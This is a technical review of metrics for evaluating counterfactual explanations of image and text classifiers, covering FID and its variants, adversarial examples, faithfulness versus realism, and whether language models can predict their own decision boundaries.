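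FID also does not depend on which counterfactual belongs to which original. Shuffling the counterfactuals among the originals would leave the means and covariances unchanged, and so the score. Hvilshøj and colleagues warn that a good image generator could therefore do well on FID by producing realistic pictures unrelated to the inputs.

If set 1 contains the originals, a method that returns every photograph unchanged gets a perfect FID of 0, so FID rewards closeness as well as realism. *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (2021) reports FID under the heading of proximity. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) uses L1 for proximity, LPIPS for sparsity and FID for realism, and finds that all three rank the generation methods similarly. All three may be measuring how little the method altered the picture, in which case they are not three separate pieces of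 evidence. Two of the methods sometimes failed to produce a result, and they had the best scores on all three measures.

### When tiny changes score best

Hvilshøj and colleagues were early to test the scores themselves, in 2021. They chose three generation methods that range from small, unrealistic changes to large, realistic ones:

- Wachter's search, applied directly to pixels
- Van Looveren and Klaise's search, which pulls the image towards a typical member of the target class
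- their own method, based on an invertible network, which both classifies images and generates them

The third method changes the network's internal code for an image until the class changes, then runs the network backwards to turn the new code into a picture. This method explains that network, whereas the other two explain an ordinary classifier, so the experiment tests the scores better than it tests the methods.

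Their first data set, FakeMNIST, has a known right answer. Each image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, is given a random new label, and a strip of ten pixels in the top left corner is coloured to match it. Only the strip now indicates the class, so a good counterfactual recolours the strip and leaves the digit unchanged.

The other two data sets are ordinary MNIST and CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity face photographs. For CelebA-HQ, the task was to add or remove makeup. In this table, IM1 and IM2 are the autoencoder scores for realism, and the last column is the share of counterfactuals on which the explained model and a second classifier agree. Lower is better in every column except the last.

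| Data | Method | L1 + L2 | IM1 | IM2 × 100 | FID | Oracle agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeMNIST | Wachter | 11.6 | 1.22 | 0.49 | 252.5 | 88% |
| | Prototype | 47.4 | 1.03 | 1.23 | 310.0 | 56% |
| | Invertible | 6.8 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 100% |
| MNIST | Wachter | 16.1 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 50.2 | 73% |
| | Prototype | 42.8 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 308.4 | 38% |
| | Invertible | 99.2 | 0.88 | 0.17 | 90.7 | 93% |
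| CelebA-HQ | Wachter | 147.0 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 205.6 | 83% |
| | Prototype | 344.0 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 484.1 | 33% |
| | Invertible | 684.3 | 1.03 | 0.53 | 98.4 | 90% |

On FakeMNIST, the invertible method ranks first on every score. This ranking is correct, because only that method leaves the digits unchanged. But the test is easy because the right change involves only ten pixels, so the most meaningful counterfactual is also the smallest.

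The scores disagree on MNIST, where turning a real 7 into a real 9 takes more ink. Wachter's method has by far the smallest distance and also the best FID, although it is hard to tell by eye which digit its images are meant to show. (Hvilshøj and colleagues write that FID also rated the prototype method above the invertible one, but in their own table the prototype method's FID is far worse.) On the faces, FID ranks the invertible method first, as it should, while IM1 and IM2 hardly separate the three methods and put Wachter's slightly ahead. A score can therefore work on one data set and fail on the next, and the number alone doesn't show when it has failed. Only the second classifier put the invertible method first on all three data sets.

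Individual images show why some scores fail. An almost entirely black picture had a better IM2 than a recognisable 8, presumably because an autoencoder can easily rebuild an almost empty picture.

Scores also depend on the numerical scale of the pixels. Hvilshøj and colleagues scored the same MNIST counterfactuals with pixel values from −0.5 to 0.5 and then from 0 to 1, retraining the scoring networks each time. On the second scale, the invertible method's IM2 rose from 0.17 to 1.47, and oracle agreement for Wachter's images fell from 73% to 48%. An IM2 of 1.47 is worse than the prototype method's 0.53 on the first scale, although the invertible method scores better when both use the same scale. Hvilshøj and colleagues also found that IM2 figures published in two papers, which had used these two scales, differed by about a factor of ten.

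### The Label Variation Score

To catch changes that fool one model without altering the picture's content, Hvilshøj and colleagues proposed the Label Variation Score. It needs data in which each image has several labels, such as "makeup", "lipstick" and "smiling". They train a separate classifier oₗ for each label l and measure how much its prediction moves between the original and the counterfactual:

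LVSₗ = (1/n) · Σ d_JS(oₗ(x), oₗ(x′))

The Jensen–Shannon divergence, d_JS, measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. Measured in bits, it runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for completely opposite ones. If a counterfactual raises the probability of makeup from 10% to 90%, the divergence is 0.53. If it lowers the probability of smiling from 80% to 78%, the divergence is practically zero. A good counterfactual for makeup should have a high divergence for makeup, probably a fairly high one for lipstick, and a low one for smiling.

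On FakeMNIST, the score was computed for the new label and for the original digit. The invertible method scored high for the label and zero for the digit. The other two methods had less effect on the label and also changed the digits. On the faces, the invertible method had a large effect on makeup, lipstick and attractiveness and a small one on smiling and high cheekbones. The prototype method had less effect on every label, which suggests that its changes worked mainly on the model it was explaining.

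The result is a profile of several scores, which is more informative than a single number but makes methods harder to rank. Evaluators also have to decide which labels should change together. If the photographs had no label for earrings, a method could add earrings to every face without affecting any score. The scores could also expose a problem in the classifier. If a counterfactual for makeup also changed the person's apparent age, the classifier might be relying on age to detect makeup.

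### Testing the scores with a random network

Väth and colleagues ran a much larger experiment in 2023, using the diffusion method from Augustin and colleagues. They took 50 photographs from each of six classes, including cheetahs, burritos and coral reefs, and tried to change each photograph into each of 11 target classes, which makes 3,300 images. They did this for every combination of four versions of the method and seven classifiers, for a total of 92,400 images.

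One of the seven classifiers, Madry, had been trained to resist adversarial examples, and another, RandomNet, had random weights. The table shows results for closely related classes, such as cheetah to leopard. Its third column gives the range across the other trained classifiers used as oracles.

| Explained classifier | Reached target class | Other classifiers see the target | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
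| Madry | 84% | 66–76% | 0.38 | 1.87 |
| AlexNet | 99% | 32–43% | 0.32 | 1.16 |
| UnetE | 99% | 36–57% | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| ConvNeXt | 95% | 28–54% | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Swin | 90% | 30–64% | 0.29 | 0.94 |
| SimCLR | 45% | 7–20% | 0.34 | 3.16 |
| RandomNet | 0% | 14–23% | 0.26 | 1.18 |

RandomNet has the best LPIPS of all, though none of its counterfactuals is valid. Its FID is also better than that of Madry, the only classifier whose counterfactuals are mostly valid for the others. Väth and colleagues average LPIPS and FID over every generated image, including those that don't reach the target class, so small changes improve a method's scores even when they fail. They suggest that generation methods should discard the failed images.

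Another part of the experiment shows that discarding failures would not be enough. Augustin and colleagues' method normally uses a second, adversarially robust classifier to help steer the edit, within 30 degrees of the direction that the explained classifier indicates. Väth and colleagues switched this help off. For AlexNet, 98% of the images still reached the target class, slightly fewer than before, but the share that the other classifiers recognised fell from 32–43% to 3–10%, so almost all the counterfactuals had become adversarial examples. Yet LPIPS improved from 0.32 to 0.28, and FID from 1.16 to 1.04. Anybody choosing between the two versions on validity, LPIPS and FID might well pick the one that produces adversarial examples.

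Väth and colleagues tested nine kinds of measure: the shares of images in the target class and still in the original class, two oracle scores, three pixel distances, LPIPS and FID. They recommend a minimal set of four:

- the share that the explained model puts in the target class
- the share that each of several other classifiers puts there
- LPIPS for closeness
- FID for realism

They drop the pixel distances because these do not match human perception. In their results, though, pixel distance and LPIPS both put RandomNet first and Madry last, and disagree mainly over SimCLR. Their case for FID is weaker still, as they include it because it is the only measure of realism on their list. They define FID as a comparison between the counterfactuals and the originals, but read a low score as a sign that the images fit the target class. If cheetahs were turned into leopards, a low score would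 mean that the results still resemble a set of cheetahs. The estimates are also rough, because each comparison uses 64 features but only 50 originals, which are too few to determine a 64-by-64 covariance matrix.

### What later work changed

The most widely adopted fix is split FID, or sFID, which keeps a counterfactual from scoring better because it shares most of its pixels with its own original. In *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023) split the photographs in half, generate counterfactuals for one half, and compare them with the untouched originals in the other. They repeat this ten times and average the results.

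FID and split FID can give very different pictures of the same methods. On a set of traffic scenes, Jeanneret and colleagues' method has an FID of 2.09, while their earlier method, DiME, has 13.70, more than six times as much. With split FID the figures are 22.13 and 26.06, a gap of only 18%, so most of the newer method's apparent advantage in realism came from its images staying closer to the originals. For changing the apparent age of faces in CelebA-HQ, one version of the newer method has a better FID than DiME (16.4 against 18.7) but a slightly worse split FID (28.2 against 27.8). Split FID still can't be used to judge a single image or to detect a realistic picture of the wrong person. The name sFID is also not a reliable guide to what was measured, because *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) describes it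 as a comparison of local windows within the images.

Many papers use a face-recognition network to check that a counterfactual still shows the same person. Jeanneret and colleagues noticed that the network's yes-or-no results were no longer informative. In their comparison of smiles, 98.3% of DiME's images passed, as did 99.9% of those from their new method. They also reported the underlying similarity on a scale from 0 to 1, with no pass mark, and it was 0.73 for DiME and 0.87 for the new method. For pictures without faces, they replace the face network with a general-purpose one. Oueslati and colleagues add a cruder check, the share of edited images in which a face detector finds no face. This share was 3.8% for the older diffusion method they tested and 2.4% for their own, even though more than 97% of each method's images had flipped the decision.

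Another newer score, COUT, measures whether the edit is concentrated on the pixels that affect the explained model's output. Ntrougkas and colleagues copy pixels from the counterfactual into the original in ten steps, from most to least changed, and record the model's output after each step. COUT is the average score of the target class along the way minus that of the original class. It is 0.9 if the model switches completely after the first step and −0.9 if it switches only at the last, even though the finished counterfactual is equally valid.

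COUT separates methods that the other scores don't. Against one deepfake detector, an older method, DISC, flipped every decision with an LPIPS of 0.018. Ntrougkas and colleagues' own method flipped 99.8% with an LPIPS of 0.036, so it looks slightly worse on both. But its COUT was 0.82 and DISC's was 0.19, so DISC had to apply far more of its changes before the detector's decision flipped. COUT uses only the model being explained, however, so adversarial noise concentrated on a few pixels could also score well.

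Ntrougkas and colleagues also question whether lower is always better. An LPIPS or FID of zero means that the method changed nothing, and a very high one means that it destroyed the picture, so the best value lies in between. Any method can also trade one score for another by editing more or less strongly. They therefore run each method at many strengths, plot COUT against FID, and prefer the method with the better COUT at the same FID. Oueslati and colleagues' curves show a trade-off that reporting a single figure can hide. At its usual setting, the older diffusion method flipped 99.8% of decisions with a split FID of 11.7, but its split FID rose above 24 when they pushed it towards 100%.

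Other researchers have changed the models used for scoring. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) keeps the FID and LPIPS formulas but computes them with adversarially robust networks, which are less sensitive to invisible noise. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) uses models that interpret both pictures and text to assess the images as a person might. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) reports how many decisions flipped and what share of those flips is not adversarial. These are improvements, but each new scoring model also fails to detect some problems.

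### Scoring a changed sentence

The same three criteria apply to text. For validity, researchers report the label-flip rate, the share of texts whose predicted label changes. For closeness, they often use edit distance, the fewest words one must insert, delete or replace to turn the original into the counterfactual. Dividing the distance by the original's length makes scores comparable between short and long texts.

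For realism, the usual proxy is fluency, measured by perplexity. A language model reads the text from left to right and gives each word a probability based on the words before it. For a text of n words t₁ to tₙ,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁))

If every word had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. Lower values mean more predictable text. (Language models actually work with tokens, which can be parts of words.)

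Suppose a classifier labels this film review negative: "The film was slow and the acting was terrible." Here are three invented rewrites that it labels positive.

| Rewrite | Edit distance | Divided by length | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film was slow but the acting was superb | 2 | 0.22 | 12.9 |
| The film was slow and the acting was terible | 1 | 0.11 | 27.8 |
| I loved every minute of it | 9 | 1.00 | 5.0 |

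The perplexities are based on assumed language-model probabilities of 0.01 for "superb", 0.00001 for "terible", 0.2 for each word of the third rewrite, and 0.1 for each remaining word.

All three rewrites count as successes in the label-flip rate. The misspelling has the best edit distance, but it is a textual adversarial example, because the classifier no longer recognises the word while a human reader still understands the sentence as before. The third rewrite has the best perplexity because it is a stock phrase, but it has nothing to do with this review. The first rewrite is the only useful explanation, and it comes second on both edit distance and perplexity.

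Edit distance also treats all replacements alike, so changing "terrible" to "awful" costs as much as changing it to "superb". Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, instead measure closeness by semantic similarity. A network converts each text into a list of numbers, e(x), and they compute the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

similarity = e(x) · e(x′) / (‖e(x)‖ ‖e(x′)‖)

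A value of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction. A counterfactual has to change part of the meaning, so the ideal value is below 1, just as the ideal LPIPS value is above 0.

Wang and colleagues' method, iFlip, prompts a large language model to rewrite a text so that a separate, smaller classifier changes its label. If the rewrite fails, the language model gets feedback and tries again until the label changes. The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, a list of the words that influenced it most, or a written critique. On average, iFlip raised the label-flip rate by 79% and lowered similarity by 5% relative to three earlier methods.

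Those averages combine very different tasks. These are the results with the language model LLaMA3.3-70B, compared with asking the same model once for a minimal edit.

| Task | Method | Labels flipped | Similarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | asked once | 92.4% | 0.868 | 34.9 |
| | iFlip, combined feedback | 100% | 0.896 | 34.5 |
| News articles, four topics | asked once | 41.6% | 0.707 | 56.6 |
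| | iFlip, combined feedback | 97.5% | 0.460 | 66.3 |

On film reviews, iFlip is better on all three scores, so validity and closeness don't conflict there. On news articles, it more than doubles the flips but lowers similarity by a third. News articles need larger edits because turning a sports report into a business report means replacing most of its content, while changing a few adjectives can reverse a review.

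Much of iFlip's gain seems to come from checking and retrying rather than from the feedback. With a smaller language model, the two methods that made a single attempt flipped 31% and 51% of the news articles, while repeated attempts with no feedback flipped 74%. Adding feedback that named randomly chosen words raised this to 79%, and naming the words that mattered most to the classifier raised it to 80%. Stopping at the first success also mattered, because further rewriting sometimes made a valid counterfactual invalid again.

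### Language models explaining their own decisions

In iFlip, one model explains another's decisions, but people also ask language models to explain their own. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, give the example of a model that classes a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 as at high risk of heart disease. A doctor asks what would have to be different, and the model replies that it would have predicted low risk at 110. The reply predicts the model's own behaviour, so anyone can test it by giving the model the altered case in a new conversation.

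It is hard to tell whether a counterfactual for a text makes the smallest possible change, because nobody can search every possible text. Mayne and colleagues avoided this problem by writing simple records out as sentences. The three tasks were to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, and whether a patient has heart disease. Each data set contained every combination of the allowed values for two to four features, which came to between 1,600 and 1,936 records. The researchers could therefore ask a model about every record, map its decision boundary completely, and find the nearest valid counterfactual for each one.

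They then measured excess distance:

excess distance = d(x, x′) − d(x, nearest valid counterfactual)

This improves on plain distance because it doesn't penalise a method when the boundary is far away. In the loan example, where the nearest approval is at an L1 distance of 8, candidate A has an excess of 0 and candidate C an excess of 17. Mayne and colleagues used Gower's distance, scaled so that 1 is the distance from one extreme of the data to the other.

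They tested seven language models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, with two kinds of request. When simply asked for a counterfactual, the models almost always gave a valid one but changed far too much. All of o3's counterfactuals were valid, but their average excess distance was 0.16 for incomes, 0.42 for houses and 0.50 for heart disease. When asked what would make a house cost more than $1.5 million, o3 answered 46% of the time with the largest house in the data, which has five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. That answer is valid, but the user learns almost nothing from it about where the boundary lies.

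When researchers asked the models for the smallest change that would alter the decision, and explained how they would measure it, the models made changes that were too small. Average validity on the income task fell from 97% to 36%. o3's validity fell to around 40%, while its excess distance dropped to between 0.01 and 0.02. Across all models and tasks, the share of exactly minimal answers rose from 2.9% to only 14.9%, and no model got above 32% on any task.

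Those very small excess distances make the models look better than they are, because the average covers only valid counterfactuals and so leaves out the harder records, as with the hypothetical method X.

Mayne and colleagues ruled out several other explanations for the conflict. It persisted under three other distance measures, 20 rewordings of each request and a more random setting of the model. When they reworded the income question 50 times for one model, 91.4% of its invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid every time, so unstable decisions were not the cause. Arithmetic was not the main obstacle either, since o3 always picked the nearest of four records when they tested it on distances alone.

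The more likely cause is that the models were not predicting their own answers. In 30 reasoning traces from a version of DeepSeek-R1, the model worked out distances correctly but treated the decision as if an outside system had made it. Explicitly instructing the model to predict its own decisions raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%. Mayne and colleagues suggest that ordinary training never rewards a model for correctly predicting how it would behave in a separate conversation.

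All seven models are now old, and these percentages may not hold for current ones. But the more capable models in the study did not do clearly better than the others, so general progress alone may not have solved the problem.

To avoid relying on the model's self-knowledge, a user could have a program put each proposed counterfactual to the model in a new conversation and ask for another if the decision stayed the same, as iFlip does with its classifier. This would have caught the invalid answers with one extra query each. Finding the smallest valid change takes many more queries. Mayne and colleagues could do it because a house had only 1,600 possible descriptions, but a real medical record has far too many to try.

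## Can realism hide what the model does?

An adversarial example satisfies the original definition of a counterfactual explanation. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, write both as the same problem:

find the x′ that minimizes d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = y′

where y′ differs from the model's current output. Computer scientists had been solving this problem since 2014 to fool image classifiers, before Wachter and colleagues used it to explain decisions. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identified conditions under which popular methods for the two purposes are equivalent, and worked out limits on how far apart their results can be.

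Researchers usually separate counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples by requiring counterfactuals to be realistic. This excludes changes that consist of faint noise. But if the model does respond to such noise, a realistic counterfactual won't show it.

### What makes an input adversarial?

Wachter and colleagues gave two reasons why adversarial examples differ from explanations. Attack algorithms use a distance that spreads tiny changes over many features, and the resulting images don't come from a possible world. Browne and Swift reject both reasons. Other researchers had shown that changing a single pixel is usually enough to make a network misclassify an image, and such a change is sparse and visible but still meaningless. Adversarial images can also work after somebody prints and photographs them with a cheap camera, so they can occur in the world. Browne and Swift argue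 that the difference lies in whether the features mean something to people, as an applicant's income does and a single pixel doesn't.

In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Freiesleben (2020) proposes that an adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual can be classified correctly or incorrectly. If a classifier were right about every image that has a correct label, it would still have counterfactuals, such as the 9 that looks most like a given 3, but it would have no adversarial examples, because no image could fool it. Freiesleben adds a smaller difference: a counterfactual has to be the closest input that changes the decision, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough.

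Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, treat a change as adversarial if no single feature moves by more than a small amount ε.

One of Freiesleben's own examples is a good test of these accounts. A woman wants a loan that a bank's model would refuse her. She claims on the form to have two more pets than she does, and the model approves her.

| Account | An input is adversarial if | Two extra pets |
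|---|---|---|
| Distance | the change is spread over many features | not adversarial, since one feature changes |
| Possible worlds | it could not occur | not adversarial, since many people have more pets |
| Meaning | the changed features mean nothing to people | not adversarial, since everybody knows what a pet is |
| Size | no feature moves by more than ε | depends on ε |
| Misclassification | the model gets the true class wrong | adversarial if she would not repay |

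Only the misclassification account explains why the bank would regard this as an attack. But under that account, whether the form is adversarial depends on whether she would repay, which the bank doesn't know. If she would have repaid, the refusal was the mistake and her lie leads to a correct decision, so the form is not adversarial. Freiesleben acknowledges that true labels are often expensive or unknown, and suggests that a better definition might refer to small changes in causally irrelevant features that unjustly influence the prediction. That definition fits the pets example whether or not she would repay, but it requires causal knowledge, and Freiesleben doubts that causal models are the right way to describe pixels.

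The example also shows that an input can be both an attack and a good explanation. Somebody contesting the decision or repairing the model would want to know that two more pets would have got the applicant the loan. So being adversarial is not enough reason to leave an input out of an explanation.

### Should explanations leave out meaningless changes?

The case for leaving out adversarial examples is mainly practical. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that deep networks behave very unpredictably on inputs unlike their training data, so a search that strays into such inputs produces an adversarial example. Oueslati and colleagues object that such an image doesn't show which features would have to change for a different decision. Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues (2022), in *Clarity*, would ask an expert whether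 the image belongs to the target class, and count it as an attack if it doesn't. A doctor who sees two scans that look identical but have different diagnoses learns that the classifier is fragile, but not which features of a tumour it relies on.

The case against realism is about accuracy. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) relies on Jacovi and Goldberg's 2020 distinction between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reaches its output. An explanation can be convincing and still be wrong about the model. Faithfulness comes in degrees, and a test of it is useful only if the explanation could fail. For example, if a method gives the same explanation after someone replaces the model's weights with random ones, the explanation can't be about the model.

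Whether realism hides what the model does depends largely on why adversarial examples exist, and Freiesleben's review shows that researchers disagree about this. One theory is that they lie in improbable regions that the training data don't cover. If so, leaving them out loses little about how the model handles ordinary inputs. Another theory, from Ilyas and colleagues in 2019, is that they exploit patterns that predict the class but that people don't use. If so, the model relies on the same patterns when it classifies ordinary photographs, and an explanation limited to changes that make sense to people leaves out part of how it classifies them.

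### A mark in the corner

The problem is easier to see with a feature that people can recognise once somebody points it out. In this invented example, a classifier sorts harbour photographs into ferries and trawlers. Most of the trawler photographs in its training data came from an agency that prints a white mark in the corner, so the classifier has learned to rely on the mark. Its score is

3 × mark + resemblance

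The mark is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and resemblance is how much the ship looks like a trawler, from 0 to 1. The classifier labels the ship a trawler if the score is at least 0.8.

Somebody wants to know why the classifier labelled a photograph "ferry". One counterfactual adds the mark. A generative model trained on unmarked photographs proposes another that redraws the ship with nets and a winch. The last column gives the L2 distance to a typical unmarked trawler, which has a resemblance of 0.9.

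| Photograph | Mark | Resemblance | Score | Distance to an unmarked trawler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ferry | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.80 |
| Mark added | 1 | 0.1 | 3.1 | 1.28 |
| Ship redrawn | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.00 |

Both counterfactuals are valid, and the redrawn ship looks much better. The model does classify that picture as a trawler, but anybody who sees only this picture will conclude that the model recognises ships, and will wrongly expect a ferry with the mark to be labelled "ferry".

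The usual safeguards all reject the more informative picture. A ferry with a mark is still a ferry, so the classifier mislabels it, which makes the picture adversarial under Freiesleben's definition. A second classifier that had never seen the mark would classify it correctly as a ferry. A realism score based on unmarked photographs, like those used to train the generator, would be worse for this picture than for the original, because the mark moves it farther from a typical unmarked trawler.

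If the classifier used only the mark, redrawing the ship would never change the label. The method would find no valid counterfactual, which would be a clue that the classifier ignores the ship. The method misleads when the classifier relies mostly on the mark but also slightly on the ship, because redrawing the ship can then change the label.

*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* argues that a poor-quality counterfactual that reveals the features a model uses is worth more than a beautiful one that doesn't. In one experiment, the researchers added something like a copyright tag to the corner of face photographs, so that it tended to occur with smiling, and trained a classifier on these photographs. To test whether counterfactuals were useful, they gave them to a simulated user with perfect knowledge, who proposed corrections to the training data. They then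 retrained the classifier and measured the share of its errors that disappeared on photographs without the misleading correlation.

All the methods they compared use a diffusion model to keep the images realistic. DiME changed the decision for 88.5% of the photographs, but its counterfactuals removed only 3.0% of the errors. The researchers' own method, SCE, changed 94% of decisions and removed 69.6% of the errors. When they repeated the test on a different type of network, SCE removed only 30.9% of the errors, and DiME's counterfactuals made the classifier slightly worse. The share of changed decisions therefore poorly predicted whether the explanations could help anyone find the tag.

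SCE searches on a smoothed copy of the explained model, which is a new network trained to imitate the old one. This helps separate a systematic flaw from an accident. A copy of the ship classifier would also respond to the mark, since it has to reproduce the original's answers, but it would be less likely to share the original's reaction to a particular pattern of noise. SCE also checks every candidate on the original model. On another copy of the tag classifier, 100% of SCE's counterfactuals still worked, compared with 12.4% of DiME's. That comparison favours SCE, because its search already used a similar copy. Smoothing also removes quirks that the original really has. Freiesleben considers substitute models more questionable for explanations than for attacks, because faithfulness to the original matters more for an explanation.

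### Sampling what the model has learned

Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, set out to measure faithfulness separately from realism. They trained a simple network to classify handwritten digits with over 90% accuracy, then used three methods to change a 9 so that the network would classify it as a 7. Wachter's search left the 9 almost unchanged. Schut and colleagues' method produced what looked like an adversarial example. REVISE, which searches the compressed code of an image generator, produced a much more convincing 7. The network was highly confident that all three images were sevens, so the researchers could not use validity to tell which one explained the network best.

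Under their definitions, a counterfactual is realistic if it could be a draw from p(x | y′), the distribution of real members of the target class. It is faithful if it could be a draw from p_θ(x | y′), the model's learned version of that distribution, implied by its parameters θ.

To sample from the second distribution, they start with a random input and repeatedly adjust it:

xⱼ₊₁ = xⱼ − (ε²/2) · ∇E(xⱼ) + ε · rⱼ

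The energy E is the negative of the model's score for the target class, taken before the model converts its scores into probabilities. The gradient ∇E points in the direction in which E rises fastest, so subtracting it moves the input towards a higher score. The random noise rⱼ keeps the runs from all ending in the same place. After many steps, the input is roughly what the model treats as a typical member of the class, whether or not a person would recognise it as one.

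They then calculate two averages:

unfaithfulness = mean distance from x′ to the model's samples

implausibility = mean distance from x′ to real members of the target class

If pictures were sampled in proportion to the exponential of the ship classifier's score, about 95% of them would have the mark, but the ships in them would have an average resemblance of only 0.58. The ferry with the mark would have an unfaithfulness of 0.52 and the redrawn ship 1.05, so the picture that the safeguards rejected does better on this measure.

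The same paper introduces ECCCo, a method that searches for faithful counterfactuals without a separate image generator. It adds two penalties to the usual search, one for high energy and one for uncertain predictions. These are some of the results on California Housing, a table of house-price data. Lower is better in both columns.

| Explained model | Method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
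| Ordinary networks | Wachter | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| Networks that also learned to generate data | Wachter | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |

For the ordinary networks, ECCCo's counterfactuals are the most faithful and the least realistic. REVISE's are about equally realistic for both kinds of network, as one would expect if the realism comes from its generator. For the networks that also learned to generate data, the conflict between faithfulness and realism nearly disappears. Altmeyer and colleagues conclude that ECCCo gives realistic counterfactuals if and only if the model has learned realistic patterns.

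The table fits that conclusion, but the differences in faithfulness are small. ECCCo improves on Wachter's method by 9% for the ordinary networks. For the simple digit network, the improvement is under 2% (0.243 against 0.247), while the distance from real images grows by 22%. ECCCo also has an advantage in this test because it searches for low-energy inputs, and the samples are low-energy inputs too.

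The measure can go wrong with simple models too. In the loan example, the raw score for approval is income minus debts, so every sampling step raises income and lowers debts, without limit. Ignoring the noise, 100 steps of one unit each would lead from (40, 20) to (140, −80). Candidate D, with an income of 200, is closer to that point than candidate A is (110 against 135), so D counts as more faithful. This is partly reasonable, since the model's score keeps rising with income. But it doesn't show where the decision boundary is, and the result depends on when the sampling stops. Altmeyer and colleagues warn that energy-based methods are sensitive to scale and settings. The sampling also needs gradients, so it doesn't work for decision trees.

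### Changing the model

If faithful counterfactuals are unrealistic because the model has learned unrealistic patterns, one solution is to train a better model. The 2026 paper on counterfactual training does this by generating counterfactuals while the model is still learning. Besides ordinary training, each round has three steps:

1. Choose some training examples, pick a random target class for each, and search for counterfactuals with the model as it currently is.
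2. Compare each finished counterfactual with a real member of the target class, and adjust the model to lower the energy of the real example and raise that of the counterfactual.
3. Take an early version of each counterfactual, in which no feature has yet moved by more than ε, and train the model to keep giving it the original label.

The second step reduces the model's tendency to favour unrealistic inputs, and its two effects gradually cancel out as the counterfactuals come to resemble real cases. The third step trains the model against adversarial examples, which takes little extra computation because the search has already produced them. For a feature that people can't change, such as age, the researchers can also ignore differences in it during the second step, which should make the model rely more on other features.

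They compared the resulting networks with conventionally trained ones, using faithful counterfactuals from ECCCo. These are the results on real data, where "cost" is the L1 distance to a counterfactual when certain features must stay fixed.

| Data | Implausibility | Cost | Validity, conventional | Validity, counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult census | no clear change | no clear change | 99% | 68% |
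| California Housing | −10.7% | −44.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Credit card defaults | −10.1% | +18.2% | 100% | 72% |
| Give Me Some Credit | −10.7% | −66.0% | 100% | 94% |
| Handwritten digits | −6.4% | +35.1% | 100% | 100% |

The paper's headline figure, a reduction in implausibility of up to 90%, comes from artificial data arranged in concentric circles. It uses a second measure, which compares whole collections of counterfactuals with collections of real cases. On the four tables of real data, that measure fell by between 25% and 63%. Faithful counterfactuals therefore became more realistic, but on real data this only narrowed the gap between faithfulness and realism.

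The networks also became much more resistant to adversarial attacks, and their ordinary accuracy hardly changed except on Give Me Some Credit. The lower validity is partly intended, because training removes small, unrealistic changes that would alter the decision. Altmeyer and colleagues say that longer searches can raise it again. On the credit card data, protecting age reduced one measure of the network's sensitivity to age from 0.20 to zero. On Give Me Some Credit, the same measure rose from 0.16 to 0.71, even though the distance between the counterfactuals and the original inputs fell by two-thirds, so that reduction may have had another cause.

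Counterfactual training would probably not fix the ship classifier. Most real trawler photographs in its training data have the mark, so a counterfactual with the mark would look realistic compared with them, and training would do little to discourage it. A counterfactual can be both faithful to the model and realistic because the model and the data share the same flaw. The method also can't help an auditor who has to explain a model that a bank is already using and won't change.

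### Help from a second classifier

When the model being explained can't be changed, most image methods get their realism from a separate model that steers the search. Augustin and colleagues use two, a diffusion model and a robust classifier, which is trained to resist adversarial examples. They chose a diffusion model trained without class labels so that everything specific to the target class would come from the classifier they wanted to explain. But an ordinary classifier's gradients are noisy, and using them alone produced images with hardly any visible change. They added the robust classifier because its gradients correspond better to things people can see, even though it was trained with class labels.

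A rule called cone projection limits the robust classifier's influence. Let v be the direction that raises the explained classifier's target probability fastest, and let w be the corresponding direction for the robust classifier. If the angle between v and w is at most 30°, the method follows w. If it is larger, the method follows a direction tilted 30° away from v towards w. A small enough step in any direction within 30° of v still raises the explained classifier's target probability, so the robust classifier can't make such a step lower it.

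The helper can still have a large effect on the picture. If v and w are at right angles, a step of length 1 moves 0.87 along v and 0.5 along w. In an extreme case, v points in an unrelated direction at every step while w stays the same. After 100 steps, the movements along w add up to 50, while those along v mostly cancel out and leave about 9. Most of the visible change would then come from the helper, even though every step moved further along the explained classifier's direction. Väth and colleagues' random network is a real case of such influence, since other classifiers assigned some of its images to the target class although the network itself never did.

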